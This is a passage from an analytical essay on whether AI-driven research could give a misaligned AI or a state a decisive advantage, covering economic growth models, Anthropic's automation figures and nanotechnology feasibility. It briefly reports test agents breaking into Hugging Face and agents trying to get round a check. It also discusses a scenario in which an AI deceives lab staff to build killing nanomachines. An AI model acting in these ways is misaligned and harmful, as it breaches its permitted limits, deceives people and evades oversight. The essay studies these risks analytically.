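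Narayanan has also qualified the general claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) defends the normal-technology framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. The original essay's argument was meant to apply however quickly AI methods advanced. The new condition seems to be a partial concession to the AI Futures Project, which in 2025 expected such self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. Narayanan still maintains that nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

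The attack on Hugging Face in July raises a different difficulty for this view. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that the risks of AI come mainly from deployment, and that a system that behaved badly would fail in less important settings before anyone trusted it with more important ones. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a developer's own test. The process worked in one sense, since the test revealed the behaviour, but the test also harmed an outside company. That is hard to square with the idea that danger arises only when organisations choose to adopt a product.

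Evidence like this may not settle much, because people who disagree about existential risk seldom disagree about current facts. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed what guests on a popular podcast had said about AI risk and found that they differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what. One of those guests, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, also denies that anyone would gain a lasting decisive advantage, but his reason is that breakthroughs spread quickly through the technology industry. This is compatible with slow diffusion if companies copy each other's methods within months while the rest of society takes decades to make good use of them.

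### Dangers this view still accepts

In their May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, which is a slow process. They rely on slow diffusion in their argument about jobs, but their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society prepares. People who cite slow adoption as a reason not to worry about AI-assisted terrorism are therefore misapplying the view.

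They accept that bioweapons are a real risk, but they don't consider it specific to AI and would focus on controlling dangerous materials and equipment. They also accept that competition can lead companies to neglect safety, and that one company's AI could do catastrophic damage if it controlled almost every consumer device. They expect serious harm from inequality, surveillance and concentrated power even without a catastrophe.

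Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. The AI Futures Project objects that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't count as speculative. It compares the pair's attitude to that of people who thought in early 2020 that a pandemic was too uncertain to prepare for. The comparison is fair if people use the label as a reason to do nothing, but Narayanan and Kapoor do recommend some preparation, including early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for critical infrastructure.

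They are much more sceptical about restricting who can have powerful AI. They write that controlling nuclear weapons was very costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because the weapons need enriched uranium, and that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. This is a problem for the wider view, because the scarcity of enriched uranium also made the bomb slow to build. If AI helped someone invent a weapon that needed no scarce material, the attacker could produce it quickly, and slow institutions would mainly hold back the people trying to defend against it.

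## How much faster technology advances when research labour multiplies

Karnofsky's copies could out-invent the world only if adding researchers makes technology advance much faster. Economists who study growth describe the relationship with an equation, the idea production function. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take it from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones and apply it to AI. It can be written as:

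dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

- A is the level of technology. In studies of whole economies, this usually means productivity, or how much people can produce with a given amount of labour and equipment.
- dA/dt is the rate at which technology improves.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is lower, some of the extra effort goes to waste, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".
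- φ (phi) measures how past progress affects further progress. It is positive if old discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if people have already found the easy ideas, which economists call "fishing out".
- δ (delta) is a constant that covers everything else, such as the quality of institutions.

Suppose research labour suddenly rises a hundredfold and nothing else changes. Progress then becomes 100^λ times as fast:

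| λ | Speed-up from 100 times the labour | Progress in one year, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times | A decade |
| 0.75 | About 32 times | About three decades |
| 1 | 100 times | A century |

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of 0.75 and cites some evidence that λ is above 0.5. It also cites an argument that λ may be closer to 1 for AI. The most able people tend to become researchers first, so a field's average ability falls as it grows, and this may explain about half of what looks like duplicated work. Copies of an AI don't become less able as their number grows. But copies of one model may be unusually prone to having the same idea at the same time, as when OpenAI's agents spent days trying to get round a check that probably didn't exist. That would make λ lower for AI than for people, and nobody seems to have measured it.

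The exponent λ applies to researchers working in parallel. If the same researchers instead each thought a hundred times faster, and their work required only thought, progress would be a hundred times as fast whatever the value of λ, because it would be as if time ran a hundred times faster for them. So where research consists only of thinking, extra speed accelerates progress at least as much as extra copies do, which agrees with Grace's guess about fast minds.

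### Ideas that get harder to find

A larger workforce may also use up the easier discoveries sooner. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with results in a range of industries, products and firms. For decades, the density of computer chips doubled about every two years, but keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which reported on an earlier version of the study, research productivity for chips falls by 6.8 per cent a year, so it halves roughly every ten years.

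The pattern is similar for the whole economy. Citing the same study, MacAskill and Moorhouse write that research effort grew about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. The average researcher therefore contributed about a twentieth as much to growth in 2020 as in 1930. According to the blog Nintil, a later study used the same method outside the United States and found the same pattern.

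These results support one answer to Fods12, that the extra researchers kept progress going as problems got harder. But the number of researchers and the level of technology rose together, so it is difficult to tell how much of the fall in productivity came from overcrowding and how much from harder problems. The difference matters for AI because overcrowding would make a sudden influx of AI researchers less effective immediately, whereas harder problems would slow them down only after they had made a lot of progress.

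On the values that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, a λ of 0.75 and a φ of about −1.4, a sudden increase in research labour would speed up progress most at first. Suppose research labour rose a hundredfold overnight and then stayed constant. The world would make about 22 years' worth of progress at the old pace in the first year, and about 78 years' worth over the first decade. By the end of that decade, progress would be only about three times as fast as before the increase. A state or a misaligned AI with a new supply of research labour would therefore get most of the benefit early, when its rivals had had little time to react.

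MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that achieving a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over the ten years, or roughly double every year.

### How much research labour AI might supply

In a March 2025 paper published by the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, measured by the number of remote human researchers who could make the same contribution. Computing power for running AI systems was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and better models and methods were increasing the amount of work the same computing power could do, at a given level of ability, about tenfold a year. Human research effort was growing by about 4 per cent a year.

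They then ask what would happen in the decade after AI matched all human research labour. In their conservative case, developers can no longer make training runs bigger and AI does not start a self-reinforcing cycle of AI research. Research effort would still grow fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold over the decade. In their aggressive case, it would grow about a hundred-trillionfold. Even the conservative figure far exceeds the 600-fold increase they think is necessary, and in their simple model it produces more than three hundred years of progress in ten.

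Because the margin is so large, the result doesn't depend on the exact growth rate. It depends much more on AI reaching the starting point, where AI systems collectively do almost all the thinking that human researchers do. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this fairly likely within a decade or two, based partly on tests of short, well-defined tasks. If AI could do only nine-tenths of the thinking, people would have to do the rest, and a millionfold increase in AI labour would mostly add to the work waiting for them.

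The simple model also leaves out laboratories, materials and the time experiments take. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this, and much of the disagreement about their conclusion is over how much to correct for it.

### Time that thinking cannot shorten

Suppose a project takes ten years, of which eight go on thinking and two on waiting for tests that nobody can hurry. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, the project would still take two years. It could therefore go at most five times as fast. In general, if a share s of a project's time is fixed and the rest becomes k times as fast, the speed-up is:

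1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/k)

| Share of time fixed | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 17 times | 20 times |

A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, so it would require a fixed share of a tenth or less. If the share were exactly a tenth, thinking would have to take no time. Computer scientists call this calculation Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web, Anthropic hit a textbook case when Claude began to write more of the company's code and human review became the constraint.

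MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment by supposing that a century of progress in a decade would need ten times as much research effort as their simple model implies. This doesn't really solve the problem, because if a fifth of the time is fixed, no amount of extra thinking can make progress more than five times faster. Their allowance makes sense only if more thinking can reduce the fixed share.

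More research labour could speed up technology in several ways. Researchers could get more from old data, or replace some physical tests with simulations. They might spend the equivalent of millions of years of human labour on choosing the most useful experiments. There would also be a strong incentive to build more laboratories, staffed first by people and later by robots. More laboratories would help most where tests can run at the same time, but they wouldn't shorten a series of tests in which each depends on the result of the last.

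They also reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could amount to a century's worth in a decade even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still. This is a fair point about civilisation as a whole, but building a weapon is a particular project. Rapid progress in mathematics wouldn't give anyone a weapon that needed two years of physical tests, though an attacker could look for one that needed little testing.

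### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), treats the limits on AI research as an economic question. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, points out that an air force short of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He suggests that people should similarly ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and lists five things that would still limit it:

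- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and machines run at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another
- a lack of data, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them
- intrinsic complexity, because some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead
- constraints from humans, including laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials
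- the laws of physics

Amodei thinks most of these limits would weaken over time as AI found ways around them. An AI might, for example, develop a laboratory method that replaced experiments on live animals. He guesses that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, about a tenfold speed-up.

He is very sceptical that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to the idea of 1,000 years in 5 to 10, which is at least as fast on average. This is because he expects an unavoidable delay at the start, while people or machines build equipment and repeat experiments a minimum number of times. After that, many projects could advance at once. A single fixed delay would hinder a patient weapons developer much less than delays that took up a fixed share of every later project.

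Much of Amodei's optimism comes from the history of biology. He argues that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the field's progress, and that the same few people often make them. Many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He concludes that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often.

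The CRISPR example is good evidence that a shortage of thinking, not just of experiments, can delay a discovery. Since humans did eventually make the connection, it also suggests that AI with only a quantitative advantage over people could find similar ideas. But if the same few people keep making the major discoveries, their ability may matter more than the number of researchers. A million copies of an average biologist might then do much less than Amodei expects from a million copies of an exceptional one, though even the exceptional one would not need more than human ability.

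Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of Amodei's essay but predicts that human imperfections and current institutions and laws will slow progress more than he expects. This seems plausible for medicine but is much less reassuring about weapons, because when Amodei lists laws and harm to people among the limits on progress, he assumes the AI respects them. A misaligned AI or a terrorist would not wait for a clinical trial, though they would still have to wait for cells to grow and would still lack data that nobody had collected.

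### Where a qualitative gap would help

An AI that was qualitatively smarter than people could ease the experimental bottleneck by needing fewer experiments. Suppose human scientists would need twenty tests in a row to make a new device work, and waiting for the tests takes up a fifth of the project. Faster thinking alone could speed up the project at most 5 times, because all twenty tests would still be needed. An AI that understood the device well enough to succeed after five tests would cut the waiting to a twentieth of the original project time, raising the limit to 20 times.

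But a very large team could choose better experiments without being qualitatively smarter, by examining every possible test in great detail before running the first one. If the AI got from twenty tests to five this way, its advantage would be quantitative. It would be qualitative only if no human team, even with decades to think, could have chosen those five tests or learned enough from them.

There is some evidence that AI is becoming good at this kind of judgement. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared how well human researchers and Claude make decisions in AI research. In April 2026, the model Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. That is an advantage over individual researchers, but it is far from showing that a larger group couldn't have chosen equally well.

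Economists can also compare better AI with more AI. Cunningham and colleagues model the effective amount of AI labour as C^γ K, where C is the capability of each AI researcher, K is the computing power that runs them, and γ (gamma) measures how much capability counts relative to the number of researchers. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Older estimates of γ lie between about 0.15 and 0.3. At those values, one extra point on the index adds as much effective labour as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies.

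Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. By the same calculation, that improvement was equivalent to running between 11 and 120 times as many copies of the older model. The range is wide, and the estimates of γ combine two studies that used different tasks and generations of models. Still, the result suggests that improving the models can matter as much as the large growth in the number of copies.

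However, a formula of this kind assumes there is no qualitative gap. In C^γ K, enough copies of a weak AI can always match a stronger one, just as enough ordinary researchers can always match a few brilliant ones in the idea production function. Someone who thinks a billion chimpanzees could never build a rocket would say this is wrong for at least some problems. So although the economic models can show how far a quantitative gap might go, they can't show that it would be enough for every problem.

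### Whether quantity can produce quality

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes an intelligence's direct reach, the problems it can solve as it is, from its indirect reach, which includes the problems it could solve by first building something more capable. His three forms of superintelligence may differ in direct reach. A speed superintelligence would do best at long chains of steps, a collective one at problems that divide into many parts, and a quality superintelligence might solve some problems that the other two could not.

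He argues that their indirect reach is the same, because each could eventually develop the technology to build the others. He adds that ordinary humans belong in the same group if we will eventually be able to build a superintelligence. This is sound, but it relies heavily on "eventually". Stone Age people had the same indirect reach as we do, if their descendants will one day build a superintelligence. The argument shows that human-level AI could lead to something qualitatively smarter, but not whether this would take weeks or decades.

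In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues argue that an explosion might not follow even if AI did all the work of AI research. Each improvement in AI could make the next one harder to find, and if the difficulty rose quickly enough, progress would slow down.

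They therefore calculate how strong the feedback would have to be. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power for training. In simplified form, their argument goes like this:

1. In recent years, the efficiency of AI algorithms and the total effort going into AI research have each roughly tripled every year. So for each doubling of efficiency, research effort seems to have to double as well, just to keep up the pace.
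2. Each doubling of efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch index by about 4.5 points.
3. Progress can therefore accelerate by itself only if a model that scores 4.5 points higher at least doubles research effort. This works out at about 15 per cent for each point.

They then estimate the actual gain. Early in 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, a fourfold gain comes to about 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

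Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but they stress that the calculation is very rough. It also depends on the estimate of past progress. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but a more recent estimate they list is ten times. If the tenfold figure is right and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls from 15 per cent to about 7 per cent, which is below their estimate of the actual gain. On the other hand, they think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. Their result is therefore not firm evidence of a large safety margin.

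The gain per point has probably also increased over time, so an average that starts in early 2025 could greatly understate the effect in recent months. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests its researchers were finding AI far more useful.

### The pace inside Anthropic

Anthropic's figures give a closer view of this feedback at one company. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where people play no part. The 26 per cent of research that Claude led in August 2026 was at level 4, where AI completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that this share was less than 1 per cent in February. By August, more than 90 per cent of the research was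 at least at level 3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction.

In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the figures "the clearest indication yet" that AI can speed up the development of future models. They are evidence of rapid change, but Anthropic produced them itself from internal records such as Slack messages. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports that the company plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor key metrics.

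The share of work that AI leads is also different from the amount of time it saves. If 26 per cent of the research had taken no time and the rest had taken as long as before, the whole would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. Saving time on the other 74 per cent could raise that speed a lot, but people might also spend much of the time saved checking the AI's work.

Anthropic's August risk report says that AI has made the company's research significantly faster, but that Anthropic does not yet believe the work is going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Even a doubling would be well below the fourfold gain that its engineers had reported for their own work. Both figures could be roughly right if waiting for experiments, computing power and other people's decisions still slows the research after each engineer has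 become faster. Alternatively, the engineers may have overestimated how much AI helped them.

METR has doubts about such surveys. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's February risk report, cites earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions. The review also criticises the report's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. In that case, a company could be well on the way to a large quantitative gap while people still supervised every project.

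AI research ought to be one of the easiest fields to speed up because its experiments run on computers, but those experiments use a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments, and 10 per cent on the final training of models. If faster thinking requires many more experiments, a shortage of chips could slow AI research just as a shortage of laboratories would slow biology. One study tried to estimate how well extra labour could substitute for experimental computing, but its results were inconclusive.

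Any acceleration may be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think it is most likely to come first in tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as software, games and mathematics. AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms, including its own, while making slow progress in subjects where answers are harder to check. They suggest that AI's improvement of itself might also be limited by whichever part of AI research it couldn't improve. For example, if a piece of software already runs at half its greatest possible efficiency, even a perfect programmer can only double its speed.

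Faster progress in a few fields could still spread to others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI that discovers a way for models to learn from far less data, which could make it better at many other kinds of work. Without a discovery like that, they expect very uneven progress, perhaps with breakthroughs in computational chemistry that lead to new materials, but slow advances in less self-contained fields. In that case, technologies that an AI could design and check mostly on a computer would arrive well before ones that needed years of physical trials.

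## How far new technology can be designed without experiments

An AI that was qualitatively smarter than people might need far fewer experiments than people do to design new technology, or perhaps none. Those who expect this tend to believe that scientists need so many experiments because they learn so little from the results they already have.

### Inferring more from less

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known argument for this belief. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes pictures of another universe. A picture of about four million bits arrives every ten years. After four pictures, physicists understand that universe well enough to predict roughly what the fifth will look like. The senders are slow, rather dim aliens who are running our universe as a simulation. Humans eventually talk them into providing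 internet access and build nanomachines in the aliens' world before the aliens suspect anything.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple", and would be considering it, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

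Yudkowsky accepts that such inference has a mathematical limit. One bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. At best, n bits can pick out one hypothesis from 2ⁿ equally likely ones, so 20 bits could be enough to choose among a million. One defender of the apple claim guesses that general relativity could be written as a computer program of less than a kilobyte. A few images can contain megabytes, so the amount of data is not obviously the problem.

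The standard reply is that the data must also be relevant to the question. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal makes this case in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. No webcam could detect the attraction. Footage of two apples falling side by side even seems to count against Newton's theory, because they move towards the ground and not towards each other. To detect the force between two objects, Henry Cavendish had to build a balance with a 160-kilogram ball and shield it from draughts.

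titotal illustrated the article with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics. The software behind them contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's, so nobody could have deduced either theory from how the objects behaved.

Defenders of Yudkowsky answer that a real photograph contains much more than the position of an apple. Its colours depend on the physics of light, for example, and an AI could also consider what kind of universe would contain cameras, apples and itself. This might let it infer surprising things from a few images, but titotal seems right that some facts leave no trace in them and so can't be inferred at any level of intelligence. This limit is less reassuring than it sounds, though, because a real AI would have the results of centuries of experiments to work from, rather than three frames of video. Whether it could design a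 new weapon without further experiments depends on whether those results already contain the particular facts it needs.

The story also supports the qualitative view less than people might expect. Its heroes are clever humans and the aliens are duller, but the humans' greatest advantage is time, since they have half a billion years while three days pass for the aliens. They also read the aliens' physics papers, so they rely on experiments the aliens have already done.

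### Tests with unfamiliar laws

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI can discover laws it couldn't have read about. It used 22 simulated worlds with strange physics, such as forces that change over time or come from invisible particles. In each world, an AI chose where to place test particles, watched how they moved, and had to submit both an explanation and a program that predicted new cases. The best of the eleven models passed in only about half of the worlds. The models consistently failed where something was hidden, such as an unseen kind of particle or an extra dimension. Predicting well also didn't guarantee understanding, since the model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations.

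The models in that study were told to look for new laws. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models no task. It placed each model in simulated rooms with balls and boxes. Fourteen of the rooms each had one altered physical law, and the study tested whether the model would notice. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified the law and supported it with experiments in 16.7 per cent of its runs. None of the other eleven models did both in any run. Claude Opus 5 also identified the law in 16.7 per cent of its runs, but an AI judge found that its experiments never properly supported its report.

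Yang and colleagues then varied the conditions for Astra:

| Condition | Laws discovered |
|---|---|
| Free exploration, up to 100 turns | 16.7% |
| Told to look for an altered law, with a clue | 28.6% |
| Up to 500 turns | 14.3% |
| Unable to build instruments | 4.8% |

More time didn't help because Astra usually stopped after about 40 turns, sometimes with questions still open. Instruments seemed to help a good deal, although the numbers are small, with about seven successes in 42 runs with instruments and two without. Even for the best model, discovery depended partly on access to the right measurement.

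These results apply to present systems, not to the superintelligence in Yudkowsky's argument, and they may soon be out of date. The British research agency ARIA tested models in five virtual worlds with hidden laws. Its *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) reports a significant jump in reasoning ability over the previous six months, though performance varied a lot between subjects. But today's models are evidently still far from Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner, even in worlds much simpler than ours.

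### Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology is the technology people most often expect a superintelligence to design from theory. The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea in detail in a 1991 thesis. He proposed factories in which belts, gears and arms of molecular size would assemble products molecule by molecule. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine that might fit on a desk, run on electricity and a simple feedstock such as propane, and make objects with every atom in its intended place.

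Nanofactories are frightening mainly because one might be able to build another. If the number doubled at each step, one machine would become more than a billion in 30 steps. Whoever had the first one could go from a single laboratory machine to an enormous industrial base without having to build ordinary factories, the step that slowed the Manhattan Project.

titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, investigated how far anyone had got. The collaboration, led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, began in the early 2000s and planned to use mechanosynthesis, which means forcing molecules together by positioning them mechanically instead of letting them collide in a liquid or gas. The material would be diamondoid, made of stiff cages of carbon atoms. The project had four steps:

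1. Show that mechanosynthesis works with diamond.
2. Use it to assemble complex structures under programmed control.
3. Run huge numbers of these operations in parallel.
4. Build a nanofactory that can make many things, including a copy of itself.

The collaboration hoped to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. According to titotal, it didn't complete even the first step.

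Almost all the published work was theoretical. One representative paper simulated a tool that would carry a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and leave them there. This is hard because chemical bonds hold the atoms to the tool. titotal compares it to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall, and then tearing your hand away. In the simulation, the atoms bonded easily to the surface, but they tended to come away with the tool when it was pulled back. A tool tipped with germanium failed four times out of five, and one tipped with silicon failed every time. Two tools that touched could also fuse and become useless.

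A later paper claimed that a better simulation showed the germanium tool working every time. titotal finds this odd but can't rule it out. So two simulations by people who knew the subject well gave different results for a single operation, and it would have taken an experiment to find out which was right.

Only one experimental team joined, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. Moriarty told titotal that ten months of work on diamond had produced just a few blurred images. Diamond surfaces are difficult to prepare, and when the microscope's tip lost its shape, the team had to move it to a metal sample, repair it and bring it back. Without clear images, nobody could check whether the carbon atoms had landed in the right place. The team switched to silicon, where it flipped a tiny switch by mechanical force.

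Other parts of nanotechnology have done better. IBM researchers spelled out the company's initials in xenon atoms in 1990, chemists have made molecules that roll across a surface like cars, and one group used a robot built from DNA to attack tumours in mice. But Moriarty said nobody had yet used such microscopes to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure, because picking up an atom and dropping it is much harder than pushing it along. titotal guessed that at the current rate nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if possible at all, and that they probably wouldn't be made of diamondoid.

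### Why simulation doesn't settle it

Physicists already know the laws that govern atoms in a nanomachine, so it may seem that an AI could simply calculate what will work. The trouble is the size of the calculation. An exact quantum description has to cover every possible arrangement of the electrons at once. If we divide space into K points in each of three dimensions, N electrons have this many joint positions:

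K³ᴺ

One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the ingredients of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. If each electron's position is limited to only ten points in each dimension, there are 10⁸⁴ possible arrangements of the electrons, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A nanomachine would have many thousands of atoms.

In practice, physicists use approximations such as density functional theory, which was used to simulate the carbon tool. These approximations are fast enough to be useful, but their errors can be larger than the small energy differences that determine whether a reaction works. titotal therefore doesn't expect theory to replace experiments.

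An AI might invent much better approximations, as people have kept doing. It could check fast methods against slow ones, or against measurements that are already public. It could also use accurate simulation only for a few basic parts and treat those parts as simple units in a larger design, as chip designers do with transistors. These possibilities are good reasons to expect a more capable AI to need fewer experiments, but they don't show that it would need none, since an error in one basic part would carry over into every machine that used it.

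Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, told titotal that the article had missed the important question of whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. He thought the answer depended on how much insight, experimental data and computing power the problem required, and he doubted that insight would be the limiting factor. He put the chance of some extremely powerful nanofactory at about 50 per cent, which he called a wild guess.

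titotal's own guess was that a million superintelligences would fail, mainly because of experiments. If the AIs relied on people in laboratories, they would have to work at a human pace. If they wanted to replace the people, they would first need to build an automated laboratory, which would take people and probably more than a few years. Kokotajlo replied that with an obedient nation to help them, the AIs might have the laboratory within a year or two.

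This disagreement is narrower than it appears. If Kokotajlo is right that insight wouldn't be the bottleneck, making the AIs smarter would help mostly by reducing the experiments and computing power needed. The remaining question would be how quickly someone could build and run laboratories.

### A lower bound and a single attempt

Yudkowsky has described tiny replicating machines that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. He calls this a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, not a forecast. He reasons that if a human can think of one way to defeat humanity, a superintelligence could find one at least as effective.

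He also told titotal that he had mostly stopped saying "diamondoid", because the word led people to worry about the lack of known methods for building with diamond. He now prefers "covalently bonded", which refers to the strong bonds in which atoms share electrons. He argues that weak forces hold parts of living cells together, and that physics allows sturdier machines that are hard for evolution to produce. titotal agrees that proteins have weak points, but objects that strong covalent bonds make up most of their structure and that their flexibility is part of why they work so well.

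A lower bound is useful only if it is achievable, and nobody has shown that this one is. *grey goo is unlikely* lists physical obstacles to microscopic machines that would outdo living things. Such a machine couldn't maintain large temperature differences across its body, for instance, and would struggle to replicate if it needed a rare material. Bacteria are a much safer lower bound because they exist. titotal is more than 95 per cent confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria and viruses is possible, but has no idea how much more impressive. The two sides disagree more about how an AI would develop better machines than about whether such machines could exist.

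In the scenario that worries Yudkowsky most, an AI sends instructions to an ordinary laboratory, deceives someone into mixing the results, and gets working nanomachines. One critic argues that this can't succeed in a single attempt. Engineers can design a circuit board that works the first time because they have already studied each part in isolation, but nobody has well-understood parts for nanomachines. An AI would need prototypes, detailed reports of how they failed, and further prototypes. It also couldn't easily hide this work inside another project, because it would learn little about nanomachines from experiments on unrelated things.

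The critic accepts that the AI might have easier ways to kill people than by building nanomachines, but most of these would leave it without anyone to supply power and new chips. If people could delay its nanomachines for years, they might have time to study and correct AI systems more capable than themselves.

Yudkowsky replied that the same style of argument would have implied in 2008 that even a superintelligence couldn't predict how proteins fold, and that some people told him so. At the time, he had claimed only that a superintelligence could solve specially chosen, easy cases. AI well short of superintelligence has since learned to predict the structures of natural proteins in general.

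His point about easy cases is the stronger part of this answer. A scientist who wants to understand a particular molecule has to study that one, even if its behavior is hard to predict, but an engineer can look for one that behaves predictably. An AI would need to find only one workable design among an enormous number. But it would have to know which designs were predictable, and it could be confidently wrong about that in an area with no data.

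### Whether a tool could do the designing

People also dispute whether developing nanotechnology would require a dangerous AI. Someone could train a narrow system to approximate the behaviour of atoms, and human engineers could use it like ordinary design software, for example to design a more efficient motor or a smaller switch. The system would not need to understand people or to plan, and humans would assemble the designs with laboratory equipment.

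One objection is that the difficulty lies in making the designs, since Drexler and the collaboration had plenty of them. According to one summary of his views, Soares would treat a narrow route to useful nanotechnology as a top priority if there were one, but doesn't expect it to be feasible. According to the same summary, Yudkowsky believes that general AI is, realistically, both necessary and sufficient for nanotechnology.

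If the narrow route worked, people with a good tool could make the invention without a machine qualitatively smarter than they are. That would be some reassurance about rogue AI, but it would increase the danger from people, since a state or a company could use the same tool.

Very few people have tried to estimate any of this carefully. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that writers have thought hard about how good AI might become but not about how difficult particular technologies would be to develop. It proposes choosing a technology, specifying the number and abilities of the AIs, and then estimating how long they would take to develop it. For example, if a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If the estimate showed that the expert-level AIs probably couldn't,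 it would at least help identify which further abilities mattered.

Pure theory has sometimes gone a long way. Epoch AI cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. His equation gives the speed a rocket gains, Δv, from the speed of its exhaust, v, and its mass before and after burning its fuel:

Δv = v ln(m₀/m₁)

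Without launching anything, Tsiolkovsky could calculate which kind of fuel would let a rocket leave the Earth. The rocket has to reach about 11.2 kilometres a second. With an exhaust speed of 4 kilometres a second, roughly what liquid hydrogen and oxygen can provide, it has to start about 16 times as heavy as it finishes. At 1 kilometre a second, closer to what gunpowder provides, it would have to start more than 70,000 times as heavy.

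This is a striking success, but Tsiolkovsky worked out what a rocket would have to do, not how to build an engine that wouldn't explode. Epoch AI also admits to picking examples that suit its argument. Theory seems best at showing that something is possible and at ruling out bad approaches. That could save an AI years of work, but it would still have to do a good deal of testing.

### Biology, where the data already exist

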